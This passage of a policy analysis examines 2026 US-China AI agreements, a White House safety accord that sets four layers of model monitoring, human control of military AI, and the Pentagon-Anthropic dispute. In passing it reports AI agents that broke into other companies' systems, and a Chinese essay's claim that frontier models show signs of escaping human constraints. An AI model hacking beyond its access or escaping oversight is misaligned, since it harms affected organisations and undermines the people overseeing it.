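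Public shaming could discourage governments from warning each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants a channel through which each side promptly warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government that does so admits a failure to its main rival. Suppose sending a warning brings a government a benefit of 3, because the other side can help contain the damage, and public condemnation would do it a harm of 8. It should send the warning only if it thinks the chance of condemnation is below 37.5%. The channel therefore depends on both governments not using private warnings as propaganda. Criticising a government for hiding an incident would have the opposite effect, because it makes silence more damaging to that government.

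### Did the dialogue meet as planned?

The first session took place before the leaders announced the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said that officials had held it during the eighth round of trade talks, just before the summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The session promised for November would therefore have been the second.

On 10 November Bessent said that the upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as yet to take place.

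Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but, by Trump's account, did not define them. News reports from the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. Unless officials met without announcing it, the governments kept their promise only if the leaders' conversation counts as a session.

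In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round. Regular meetings would therefore be a better sign of cooperation than an agreement to talk.

### Six companies and a "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord calls for at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

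| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | Monitors models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems are fixed |

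The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates none. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord and the US-China dialogue include some of what critics had asked for. The accord adopted outside evaluators and, in a loose form, common standards, both of which Amodei had proposed in his essay of 12 September. The dialogue made a small start on an agreement with authoritarian governments, which he also wanted. Neither document limits the pace of development, which would have hurt the companies most. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

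The accord may also have taken the place of stronger rules. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Some members of Congress had been pressing for quick action, and the signing ceremony gave their undecided colleagues a reason to wait. The accord could also have reduced public demand for legislation, much as an apology won back approval for the government in Tingley and Tomz's experiments.

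David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the accord on X, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. That fits his earlier dare to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. He can also point to xAI, which ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey that summer but has now promised to let in an outside auditor.

A strong federal law may have had little chance that autumn even without the accord, so it is hard to say what the accord replaced. Trump opposed strong rules before he signed it and again in Shenzhen, and Congress would have needed his signature or two-thirds of each chamber to enact a law. The case against the accord is stronger for later years, when legislators may still cite it as a reason not to pass a law that has a better chance.

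Outsiders will struggle to check whether companies comply. According to Mascellino, the internal teams and the auditors report to the company's own board. Wang, Huang and colleagues also had trouble checking whether companies complied with the 2023 White House commitments.

### Human control of military AI

The last of the autumn's agreements concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

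Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then only of major actions and operations. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign. "Involved" is just as vague, because it would include an officer who approves a list of targets after looking at it for ten seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

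The promise added little to existing US commitments. Since 2012 Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 position covers more than nuclear weapons but is much vaguer.

It also shows how much a government's answer can depend on who is asking and what agreeing would lead to. In December 2025 the US voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that 164 countries supported. Less than a year later it accepted a general principle on the same subject from China, its main rival. The UN resolution was part of a process that might lead to a treaty with inspectors and definitions, while the understanding with Xi included neither.

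### Why did the governments act?

None of the officials who explained these agreements gave public criticism as a reason. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying it began at Trump's direction. China's foreign ministry presented it as part of a stable relationship with the US, but insisted that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

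This silence is only weak evidence that criticism had no influence, because leaders who give in to pressure seldom admit it, as the Ugandan case suggests. The timing and content of the agreements are more informative.

| Possible reason | US-China dialogue and channel | White House accord | Position on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm | Fits the timing | Fits the timing and some of the terms | Little sign |
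| The summer's AI incidents | Fits the purpose of the channel | Fits the wording on hacking | Little sign |
| Trade bargaining | Fits the setting | No visible link | Same summit, but no visible exchange |
| Leaders' own interests | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

Public alarm may have contributed to the September agreements, which came within three weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. According to Berkowitz, Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 September. ABC News says warnings from Amodei and Altman helped set the stage for the summit. But most of that month's critics addressed companies or Congress, and very few had asked for an incident channel with China.

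The incidents had a clearer influence on the texts. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects this wording to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. A channel for AI incidents also makes more sense after AI agents have attacked another company. But the largest break-in happened in July, and neither government announced anything until late September. Critics may have kept the incidents in the news until the summit gave both leaders a reason to act.

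Trade bargaining explains why the US and China agreed less well than it explains where they talked. Bessent leads on both trade and the AI dialogue, and the first session took place within the trade talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the September results, which included a two-month extension of the trade truce and Chinese purchases of American coal. If China had been offering cooperation on AI safety in exchange for concessions, it would probably have wanted better access to American chips. But the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and Bessent still secured the military agreement. The agreement may have required too little of China for it to demand anything in return.

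Both presidents also had personal reasons to agree. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when the public had become worried about AI. It let him show concern without accepting the regulation he opposes. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Xi could present China as the responsible power, especially while Trump was resisting guardrails, and meet the American president as an equal.

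Criticism therefore contributed most to the accord, whose terms overlap with what critics had proposed that month. It probably affected the timing of the US-China dialogue, although the two governments had agreed to something similar in 2023 without any AI break-ins to prompt them. There is hardly any evidence that criticism affected the military position.

The American government's underlying view of regulation doesn't seem to have moved either way. Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to approving of minimum guardrails in eight weeks. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day he approved of guardrails, he also told other leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Kratsios had said the same at the UN fourteen months earlier.

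### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic told the US Department of Defense that it would not drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. It wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to let a supplier restrict lawful uses of its product. After talks failed, both sides argued their case in public. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

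Courts have disagreed about whether the government was punishing criticism. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

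If the Californian court is right, the case is a clear example of backlash and a warning to other companies that might criticise the government. If the appeals court is right, the government objected to Anthropic's control over a military tool and would have objected even if the company had complained only in private. Both explanations could be partly true. The public quarrel also made it harder for either side to back down, because doing so would have made Anthropic look insincere or the department look as though it took orders from a supplier.

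Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude on the department's terms, but this gave it little leverage because other developers were willing to take its place. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Many users and some AI researchers criticised OpenAI for this, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI, which needs customers and staff, quickly added wording against the surveillance of Americans. The government made no concessions in the dispute, as it could find another supplier.

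The government kept some ties with Anthropic despite the company's criticism. Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord. In November the administration took credit for an agreement with Xi that resembles one of Anthropic's two limits. That agreement gives nobody the power to object if the department breaks its word, which a contract would have given Anthropic.

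### Warnings from inside China

Foreign critics have had an even harder time reaching the Chinese government, and Gruffydd-Jones's experiments suggest that American criticism can increase Chinese citizens' support for their government. Some of the most striking Chinese warnings about AI have come from people who can't plausibly be accused of serving a foreign power. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has joined Western colleagues in warning of extreme risks since 2023. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

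In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

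The essay gives a general warning and doesn't condemn a named actor, so it isn't shaming in the strict sense. Its advantage is that Chinese officials can agree with it without appearing to give in to foreigners. The Chinese nationalists who campaigned against foot-binding had the same advantage.

But the essay may be a result of government policy more than a cause of it. *Qiushi* publishes what the party leadership is willing to let members read. Xi had called for human control of AI in September, and on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The essay could have been preparing officials for decisions the leadership had already made. It could also have been meant to give foreign readers further evidence that China is the more responsible power. A law that stopped a Chinese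 developer from releasing a profitable but dangerous model would be much better evidence that the warnings had changed policy.

The essay could still matter in the United States, where developers and officials often say they can't slow down because China won't. A warning in the party's own journal makes that argument harder to sustain, and gives American critics a source other than American campaign groups. So far it has not changed what the administration says in public. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
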